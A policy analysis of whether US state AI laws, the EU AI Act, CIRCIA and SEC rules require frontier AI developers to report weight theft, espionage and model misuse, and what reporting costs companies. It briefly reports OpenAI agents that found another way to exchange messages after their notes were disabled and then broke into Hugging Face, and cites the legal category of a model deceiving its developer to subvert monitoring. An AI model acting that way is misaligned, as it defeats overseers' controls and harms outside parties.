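Anthropic's Logan Graham asked Congress for "good and quick and sensitive channels" to report new AI threats, according to Axios. That request was also lobbying, but such channels would make the other lobbying less of a problem. If investigators could send account records, addresses and dates straight to an agency before the company's policy staff had written anything, officials could judge the evidence without first deciding what they think of export controls.

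## Which reports does the law require?

Developers made nearly all of the disclosures described so far voluntarily, and the law requires few. If foreign spies copied the weights of a privately held American developer's best model tomorrow, and nobody had yet been harmed, none of the state AI laws would require the company to tell anyone. It would probably have to tell the European Commission within five days.

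### What counts as a critical safety incident?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach. The fines for not reporting apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

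The laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. The Californian text, which a policy database reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
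3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define the term in the same words.

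"Catastrophic risk" has a definition of its own, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical in the three states. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

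- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

### Must a developer report stolen weights?

Under the state laws, a developer must report the theft of a model only once the theft has led to death or injury. A developer that discovered in March that someone had copied its model would not have to report it then. If the thieves used the model to attack a hospital in October and a patient died, the developer would have to report the incident. But it would first have to learn that its model was involved, and a stolen model runs on the thief's computers, where the developer has no logs.

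All three laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident that could kill or seriously injure someone very soon. On the natural reading, the event must already be a critical safety incident, so the deadline applies to stolen weights only if someone has already been hurt and further injuries are likely to follow very soon. The rule works better for a model that deceives its developer, because such deception counts as a critical safety incident even if no one has been hurt.

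A lawyer could instead argue that stealing a model's weights falls under the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Property includes intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could well be worth more than $1 billion. But the loss has to come from something a frontier model did, which rules out a human spy copying the file. The argument is stronger if an AI agent stole the weights without supervision, or if the model copied itself out. Even then, the developer still has its own copy, so it isn't obvious that it has lost any property. The laws also don't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as a loss of property.

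California's SB 53 has a second definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower protections. That definition also covers unauthorised access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". It helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

New York briefly had a rule on stolen weights. According to the National Law Review, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights". The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been injured. A foreign intelligence service's theft of a leading model would probably have qualified.

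The state then rewrote the Act to bring it closer to California's law, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* indicates. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's but dropped the rule on theft, even though a quick report would have been especially useful there.

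### Who receives the state reports?

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
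| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Open to public-records requests? | No | No | No |

The Illinois fines come from the engrossed bill, an earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly. Many of the Illinois duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The section on incident reports sets no later starting date, so it appears to apply when the law takes effect in January 2027.

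The reports can be very short. A developer has to give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies for reporting and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California's and New York's forms also include a question about whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. None of the states requires the developer to provide network addresses or say who it thinks was responsible, although an FBI agent would probably ask about these first.

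State officials may pass a report on to the federal government, but they don't have to. California and Illinois tell them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before sharing one. Developers have more choice about where to send the 24-hour reports, because the appropriate authority can be any law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. A developer could satisfy that rule by calling the FBI or, in some cases, the local police.

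These laws could still indirectly require a developer to report a theft. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and each can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. A developer whose framework promised to tell the FBI about stolen weights would therefore have to do so. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to restore some of what the legislature removed.

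### The European rule

The EU's AI Act covers theft better, although its wording is untidy. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in full. Article 55 itself doesn't set a deadline in days.

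The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. The relevant part, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives companies:

- two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
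- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The five-day deadline expressly covers "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", even if nobody is hurt. The code defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or "an unauthorised actor".

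A company reluctant to report could still argue that the deadlines do not cover every theft of model weights. The deadlines apply when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach. If a hacker got in through a phishing email and copied the weights, the hacker took the model, but the model did not cause the break-in. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, similarly describes incidents caused by the development or use of a model.

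The company could also point out that the Act's definitions override the code's. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) gives essentially the same list. Stolen weights aren't on it, unless the theft counts as serious harm to property.

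Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, so the guidance doesn't settle the question. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

Both of the company's arguments are weak, and a careful developer would report a theft by outsiders. The code includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, and its drafters would hardly have listed such thefts if they never counted.

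Under the code, a failed theft attempt is a near miss. The company doesn't have to file an incident report, but it may have to update its Model Report, the safety document it gives the AI Office, if the attempt seriously weakens the company's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. An intruder who got within one password of the weights might weaken the argument that much, but a clumsy phishing email wouldn't.

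The European reports are also much more detailed than the American ones. The first report must describe the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days after resolving the incident. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep the information confidential.

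Companies that break these rules could face fines and restrictions on selling in Europe, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. Enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

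### The unfinished federal rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, would fill much of the gap in the United States. It requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. An incident must be "substantial" to require a report, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). *CIRCIA Federal Incident Reporting* explains that this includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the theft of model weights would qualify even if nobody was injured.

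But companies don't have to report anything until CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency has repeatedly missed its target dates for finishing it. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and was supposed to finish the rule by October 2025. It then moved the target to May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* (2025). A lapse in Department of Homeland Security funding delayed public meetings from the spring to June. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) gave September as a possible date for the rule. The rule was still unfinished on 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

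Companies' objections caused some of the delay. Companies told CISA that the proposal covered too many businesses, would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and did little to fit in with other reporting rules, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also disliked how much sensitive information they would have to hand over. CISA may narrow the rule in response, so it's uncertain which companies it will cover. AI isn't one of the 16 critical sectors, but information technology is, and the 2024 proposal would have covered most large companies in that sector, probably including frontier developers.

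CIRCIA is also the law most likely to get a report to the FBI, because it requires CISA to share what it receives with other appropriate federal agencies. It exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand the information, then issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce it. CIRCIA doesn't cover failed attempts, since an incident must actually endanger information or systems.

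### What listed companies must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies, but not private ones, to disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days. The rule has applied to Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, since December 2023, and to Anthropic since it became a listed company in November 2026.

The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but an investigation can reasonably take a while. If Anthropic discovered a theft on the 1st of the month and decided on Monday the 15th that it was material, the filing would be due on Friday the 19th.

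The filing has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It doesn't have to name the attacker, and the company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The filing is public, so the attacker can read it too. A company that fails to file risks an SEC enforcement action, with a penalty that depends on the case.

The theft of model weights would almost certainly be material for a company whose main asset is its latest model. Investors would want to know that someone else had a copy of what they had paid for, even if the company still had the model, its customers and the computers to run it on, and the thief was a foreign intelligence service unlikely to launch a competing product. A company could reasonably not disclose the theft of an old, small model.

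Under the rule, the US attorney general can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the attorney general can add up to 60 final days on national-security grounds, for a maximum of 120 days in total. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC.

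Companies normally request this delay through the FBI, so a publicly traded developer that wanted to keep a theft of weights out of the news would have a strong reason to call the FBI quickly. AT&T obtained two delays in 2024, after hackers took call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and disclosed it in July.

### Four cases

The table shows how these laws apply to a frontier developer that sells its models in Europe. It groups the three states because their definitions match, and it covers CIRCIA on the assumption that the final rule resembles the 2024 proposal.

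| Case | State AI laws | EU Act and code | CIRCIA, once in force | SEC rule, if the company is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker breaks into an internal forum, as in 2023 | No report | Probably no report | Possibly, within 72 hours | Only if material |
| Someone tries to steal weights and fails | No report | No incident report; possibly an updated Model Report | No report | Almost certainly no report |
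| Someone steals weights, with no known harm | No report | Probably, within five days | Probably, within 72 hours | Probably, four business days after the company judges it material |
| A state group uses the model to attack others | No report, unless the attack meets the definition of a catastrophic risk | Probably, within five days, or two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | No report from the developer | Usually no report |

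No law clearly requires an incident report about a failed attempt to steal weights. This is understandable, since large companies face attempted break-ins every day. But a serious attempt by a capable group shows what the group wants and how it works, and the same group may try another developer next.

If the 2023 forum break-in happened again today at a privately held developer, the law would still not require a report. The hacker took no weights, and the European code's wording about a model's involvement hardly fits stolen discussions. CIRCIA might change this if CISA considered the loss of confidential research substantial. If an intruder also took personal information such as Social Security numbers, state data-breach laws would require the company to notify the people affected and often a state attorney general.

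The state laws are harder to apply when someone uses a model to attack others. In the campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. That probably counts as meaningful human oversight, so the campaign wouldn't have been reportable even if it had caused $1 billion in damage. It would have come closer to being reportable if the same hackers had left Claude to work alone, but a developer's duty to report shouldn't depend on how closely the attackers supervised the model.

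The European code fits this case much better, because it lists cyberattacks alongside stolen weights. Anthropic had signed the code by the time it detected the campaign, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules. Anthropic hasn't said whether the AI Office was among the "relevant authorities" it told.

CIRCIA and the SEC rule put the duty to report on the organisations under attack, since the attackers didn't break into the developer's own systems. A bank that lost data in such a campaign might have to tell CISA and its shareholders. The bank might not know that an AI model was involved, and a developer that knew wouldn't have to tell CISA or the shareholders.

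### Who has to tell the FBI?

None of these laws specifically requires a developer to report to the FBI. A separate federal rule does, but only for companies cleared to do classified work, which must promptly send the FBI a written report of "actual, probable or possible espionage" at any of their locations. Because the rule covers even possible espionage, a developer with such a clearance would probably have to report stolen weights, and perhaps also a forum break-in by someone whose employer it couldn't identify.

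The laws on cyber incidents probably don't apply to the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, because a device that picks up voices doesn't need to touch the company's computers. The state laws and the European code don't cover stolen conversations. OpenAI therefore seems to have had no legal duty to report the case, in which prosecutors now allege ties to a foreign government, unless it had a clearance that brought it under the espionage rule. Adversarial distillation falls outside the same laws because the copier never obtains the weights.

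None of the four cases in the table, as described, would be reported to a state regulator. A developer would report stolen weights if they led to an injury, and the regulator could then decide not to tell the FBI. State regulators are more likely to receive reports of a model deceiving its own developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found another way to exchange messages after the company disabled their notes, and then broke into Hugging Face. If this amounted to deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

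Outsiders can't check whether a developer reported an incident, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. California must publish an anonymous summary of critical safety incidents each year, starting in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. These summaries may show how many incidents there were, but they won't include the theft of a model's weights by a foreign spy if the developer knew of no injuries.

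## What does reporting cost a company?

The law seldom requires AI developers to report intrusions or state-actor activity, so they usually have to decide whether a report is worth the trouble. A private call to the FBI is almost no burden in itself, but it can harm the company later if the information reaches a regulator, a court, a newspaper or a competitor. There is little data on how AI developers weigh these risks, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

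### Regulators and courts

A hacked company is the victim of a crime, but a regulator may treat the break-in as evidence of poor security. In Europe, the company may have to report the break-in to the authority that could fine it. *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), by the French regulator CNIL, explains that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to secure personal data and to notify the authority of breaches.

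The FBI doesn't fine companies for poor security. Christopher Wray, then its director, said in 2018 that the bureau treated hacked companies as victims and didn't see it as its job to pass their information to regulators. A later director could change that policy.

Customers and shareholders often sue when a break-in becomes public. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents through a process called discovery, so the plaintiffs can ask for engineers' emails about the problem and for whatever the company told the FBI. Early reports are risky because they are often wrong. If a company tells an agent on Monday that the intruder took nothing and finds on Friday that files are missing, the plaintiffs' lawyers will ask why its account changed.

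Legal privilege protects some documents from discovery, mainly confidential communications with lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire investigators after a break-in. A company can lose this protection if it shows the investigators' report to outsiders.

A company that shares a report on an attack with the government may find it harder to withhold that report in a lawsuit. Hackers broke into the American law firm Clark Hill in 2017. Its client Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, blamed the Chinese government for the attack and sued the firm for failing to protect his information. In January 2021 a federal judge ordered Clark Hill to hand over a security consultant's report on the attack, partly because the firm had shared it with the FBI and with its own managers and IT staff, which suggested that the report wasn't just for the lawsuit.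 The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has also refused to let companies show privileged documents to the government and still withhold them from everyone else.

A careful company can avoid most of the risk to its legal privilege. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the company gives up very little protection by sending the FBI a list of network addresses and login times. It can withhold its lawyers' assessment of whether it was negligent, since the FBI mostly needs the addresses.

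### Customers, investors and rivals

Customers, investors and rivals can react only to what they hear about, so their reactions are a much better reason to avoid a blog post than a call to the FBI. A public report can alarm customers who lost nothing, help other attackers if the company hasn't fixed the weakness, and give a competitor's sales staff something to quote. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices fell and trading rose when companies disclosed their first hack, but that the market's reaction was short-lived. It also found that the attacks affected the companies' policies for up to five years.

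A frontier developer that reports stolen weights may also be giving state regulators evidence that it broke the promises in its own safety framework. Violations are easier to show when the promises are specific.

### What can a developer tell the government about its users?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a company can voluntarily disclose about its customers. The main rule appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010). The rule distinguishes the contents of communications, which for a chatbot would be prompts and answers, from records about the customer, such as a name, payment details or login times.

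| | To a US government agency | To another company |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Customer records | Only under an exception | Generally allowed |

Lawmakers wrote the Act with email and remote data processing in mind. It isn't settled how far it applies to chatbots, but a cautious developer will assume it does. The Act protects customers, so it doesn't stop a developer from giving the FBI its own server logs after a break-in by someone who never had an account. Reporting state-linked account abuse and adversarial distillation is harder because the suspects are nominally customers.

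Four exceptions matter most:

- **Emergencies.** A provider can disclose both contents and records to the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay. The user linked to Iran who compiled advice on targeting US naval forces might well qualify. A Chinese official who summarises news about dissidents probably wouldn't.
- **The provider's rights or property.** A provider can disclose what is necessary to protect itself. This fits distillation well, because the developer is the victim. It fits less well when hackers use a model to attack a chemical company, since the exception doesn't mention protecting other people's property.
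- **Consent.** Developers' terms often say that they may share information with the authorities. A developer can argue that a spy who clicked "I agree" agreed to this as well, though a court might want clearer consent.
- **Crimes found by accident.** A provider can give law enforcement contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A team that searches for hackers all day would have trouble calling its discoveries inadvertent.

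If none of these applies, the developer can tell the FBI in general terms that it has seen something worrying and wait for a legal demand. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, but the FBI generally needs a warrant for recent prompts. These requirements protect ordinary users from companies that are too eager to help the police, but they can also cause days of delay while an attack is under way.

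The Act's definition of a government agency includes only American ones, so under it a developer can give customer records to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre more easily than to the FBI. European privacy law may still restrict such disclosures.

According to FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, the attorney general must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about. The count excludes emergency disclosures that companies make only to other agencies, such as CISA or the NSA.

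A company's privacy promises can be stricter than the Act. If Amazon broke its promise to keep customers' prompts from the models' developers, even to help catch someone copying a model, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat that as deception. AI developers also risk losing users' trust. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would stop if they thought the company regularly sent conversations to an intelligence agency. A developer can reassure them by publishing its rules for referrals and how many it makes, without identifying any case.

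### Why not just tell the other developers?

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from conspiring against customers or other competitors, makes companies cautious about sharing information with one another. Few people would object if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged technical signs of copying, but if they agreed to refuse service to Moonshot, it could complain that three larger rivals had conspired against it.

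In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC tried to calm such fears about sharing cybersecurity information. They said "properly designed" sharing of threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and limited and doesn't include competitive secrets such as prices. Congress added an antitrust exemption in 2015. But CNAS points out that distillation doesn't fit these rules neatly, because the copiers misuse a commercial service instead of breaking into a network or planting malware.

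CNAS wants the two agencies to issue similar guidance on distillation and to confirm that the Stored Communications Act allows companies to exchange account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashed prompts are the hardest part because they are made from the prompts themselves, so a lawyer could dispute whether they count as contents under the Act.

Antitrust law allows a company to make a referral to the FBI, but it makes referrals less useful if it leads each company to report only the part of a campaign it saw. The agencies' 2014 reasoning seems to apply just as well to distillation, so antitrust is probably one of the easier concerns to resolve.

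### How often do companies keep quiet?

In 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware gang that locked victims' files and demanded money for the key. For seven months the bureau could see whom the gang had attacked, including victims who hadn't reported it, who normally can't be counted. Only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported possible problems to law enforcement, FBI Director Christopher Wray said in Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023).

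The other 80 percent missed out on a great deal of help. The FBI had copied the gang's decryption keys and offered them to more than 1,300 victims, which it said prevented at least $130 million in ransom payments. One food company avoided paying $10 million. The operation was secret, so victims didn't know the FBI had the keys. Those who decided not to call were judging by what the FBI usually did for companies like theirs. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) reports that federal officials had already spent several years trying to ease victims' worries about reporting.

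Most of Hive's victims were organisations such as schools and hospitals, so the 20 percent figure can't be applied directly to frontier developers, which have more lawyers and better contacts in Washington. But a ransomware victim badly needs help because it can't use its files, while a company can keep working after a spy copies its research.

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares companies' share prices after cyber-attacks they disclosed to investors with share prices after attacks they withheld. It counts an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. The sample covers 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on American stock markets between 2010 and 2015.

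| Type of case | Number of attacks | Average fall over three days | Average fall over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack | 143 | 0.33% | 0.72% |
| The company withheld the attack and outsiders discovered it | 47 | 1.47% | 3.56% |

The companies treated the remaining 86 attacks as immaterial. For a company worth $500 billion, the monthly falls would be $3.6 billion and $17.8 billion. Shares in companies that had kept quiet for at least 14 days fell by an average of 4.83 percent in the month after the discovery.

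Punishment for the cover-up may explain part of investors' reaction, but probably not all of it. Amir and colleagues found that the withheld attacks were also worse than the disclosed ones, both in the amount and type of data stolen and in the companies' own damage estimates. Managers seem to withhold the more serious attacks. The study found no sign that law enforcement had asked for silence in any of the withheld cases.

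The paper also estimates when managers choose to disclose an attack. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether a company is safe or hiding an attack, so in theory they mark its shares down a little to allow for a hidden attack. The markdown equals the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average damage from one. A manager gains by disclosing an attack only if the news would lower the share price by less than this markdown.

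The average loss after disclosure was 0.72 percent. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers will disclose, the largest is twice the average, or 1.44 percent. That is about 40 percent of the average loss from a hidden attack, which was 3.56 percent. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40 percent chance that the company is hiding one.

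The 40 percent figure is rough because it depends on that even spread and on attacks that outsiders discovered. But the general idea, that companies mostly admit what people already suspect, suggests that they will often leave espionage unreported. A foreign intelligence service that steals an AI model has no reason to tell anyone. By contrast, the hackers who stole LinkedIn's passwords posted them online to get help cracking them, and Target's customers and their card companies noticed the theft of card numbers.

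*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that companies probably keep quiet about attacks because they fear lawsuits, though they usually say the attacks were immaterial. The study's own results complicate this explanation, because the silent companies were less likely than the others to be in high-tech industries, where the risk of lawsuits is high. Disclosing an attack can lead to lawsuits, but so can being caught hiding one, and the second risk may have mattered more in high-tech industries.

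### Silence at Uber

Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, is the best-known example of what can happen to someone who hides a break-in. According to the appeals court's account, reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a hacker stole data about Uber's drivers in 2014, and the FTC began investigating the company's security. Sullivan joined in 2015 and testified to the FTC about how Uber protected its data. In October 2016 hackers got in again in much the same way. They took the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers and, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, the details of 57 million customers.

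Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the theft. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement presented the theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards people for finding security flaws. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just downloaded unencrypted data.

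Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers hadn't downloaded any data. When the chief executive learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC withdrew its settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with additional reporting duties. Uber also paid the states $148 million.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

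The case alarmed security staff at other companies, but it doesn't make every unreported break-in a crime. Sullivan was in trouble because he helped mislead a federal agency that was already asking about Uber's security. An AI developer that isn't under investigation and doesn't call the FBI is in a very different position. But a developer can come under investigation quickly. OpenAI received a subpoena from Alabama within weeks of announcing that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

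### Disclosure at SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed its break-in quickly but still spent years in court. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers, including US government agencies, installed. A security company discovered the code in December 2020, and SolarWinds told investors within days. Its shares lost about a quarter of their value over the next two days, and it later paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

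In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It based part of its case on internal messages and presentations in which employees had criticised the company's security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack, but let the SEC continue with its claim that an older statement on the company's website had exaggerated its security. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, nearly five years after SolarWinds disclosed the attack.

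The claims over the disclosure failed, so the case is weaker evidence against reporting than security chiefs tend to assume. But Brown faced a fraud case for two years, and a lawyer advising a company on the day of a break-in can't promise that a similar case won't follow.

In both cases, much of the company's legal trouble came from what it had said about its security before the break-in. The break-in gave investigators a reason to compare those statements with the facts. An AI developer can reduce the legal risk of a future report by not exaggerating its security now.

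Vague disclosures have also led to fines. In 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for playing down how the same Russian campaign had affected them. Unisys paid the most, $4 million. It had described the risk of a break-in as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already got in. This may be one reason Anthropic wrote before its flotation that people had already applied for jobs there under false identities, and not just that they might.

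### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these risks can add up to silence. A company that cares only about its own costs reports when

B + qD > pL

B is the value of the help a company gets from reporting. If the company doesn't report, q is the chance that someone discovers this, and D is the resulting loss. If it does report, p is the chance that the report leaks or that someone uses it against the company, and L is the resulting loss.

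Suppose, for illustration, that B is $2 million, D is $20 million, L is $50 million, q is 0.3 and p is 0.2. The left side is $2 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $8 million, and the right side is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, so the company stays silent. If the government could halve p, the chance of a leak, the right side would fall to $5 million and the company would report.

The company would report if p fell below 0.16. With p still at 0.2, it would also report if q rose above 0.4 or the help were worth more than $4 million. A large developer's dollar amounts might all be a hundred times larger, but the decision would be the same.

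State espionage is probably less likely to be discovered than ordinary crime, because spies try to stay hidden. A developer's employees may make discovery more likely, since someone told the New York Times about OpenAI's 2023 break-in within about fifteen months. The people who decide whether to report may also face different risks from the company's. An executive who expects to leave next year may not worry much about a discovery in three years, while a security chief who remembers the Sullivan case may worry a great deal.

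The biggest omission is the benefit to everyone else. Suppose the report contained indicators that let four other developers block the same attacker, saving each of them $5 million. The total benefit of reporting would then be $28 million, against an expected cost of $10 million. The company would still stay silent, because $20 million of that benefit would go to the other developers, some of them its competitors.

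### Could fines change the decision?

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a mathematical model of two companies, whose security depends partly on each other's, and an authority that uses their reports to warn others. Reporting makes the other company safer but not the one that reports. If reporting costs anything and nobody checks compliance, neither company reports, even when the law requires it.

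The authority can audit companies at random and fine those with unreported breaches. In the model, a company that reports a breach bears the cost of disclosure, q₂. One that stays silent bears no cost unless an audit finds the breach, and then it bears q₂ plus a fine, S. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an audit is at least q₂/(q₂ + S).

By this formula, the American state fines look weak. If reporting has an expected cost of $10 million, as in the example above, and the fine is California's maximum of $1 million, the chance of getting caught would have to be 10/11, or about 91 percent. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of up to $600 million, so the chance would only have to be 10/610, or less than 2 percent. Real fines would usually be below the maximum, and getting caught has other consequences, as Uber found, but the difference would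 still be very large.

Large fines also create a problem, because an audit that finds an unreported breach can't show whether the company hid it or never noticed it. In Laube and Böhme's model, both kinds of company pay the same fine. This encourages companies to look for intruders, but very frequent audits can push them into spending more on security than it is worth. Laube and Böhme conclude that compulsory reporting helps when companies' security depends heavily on one another's, disclosure costs little, companies detect most breaches and the authority is good at turning reports into useful warnings. They also find that penalties can be hard to set so that the law does more good than harm.

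Frontier developers meet some of these conditions. The same hackers and copiers target several of them, so a warning from one could help the others a lot. Disclosure costs are the main obstacle, and the authority's usefulness is uncertain.

The state AI laws are also more lenient than the model toward developers that don't know about an incident, because a developer that doesn't look very hard may never discover anything it has to report. A developer that does find an incident knows better than the state when it found it. Regulators often rely on the discovery date that a company gives them, according to HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, and a company that wants more time has a reason to give a later one.

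## Does reporting invite government control?

Fines and lawsuits cost a company money, but a developer that reports a break-in may also worry about losing control of its own work. An order about whom it may hire, what it may research or which models it may release is much harder to get rid of than a lawsuit. The fear runs roughly like this:

1. A company that reports a break-in tells the government that it can't protect something vital to national security.
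2. Governments respond to such news with restrictions, secrecy or a takeover.
3. So a company that values its independence has a reason to keep break-ins to itself.

Until late 2026, there was little evidence from the AI industry that reporting to government leads to restrictions. Then news came out that the National Security Agency had asked developers to stop some of their research after they reported their findings to the agency.

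### What Washington already knows

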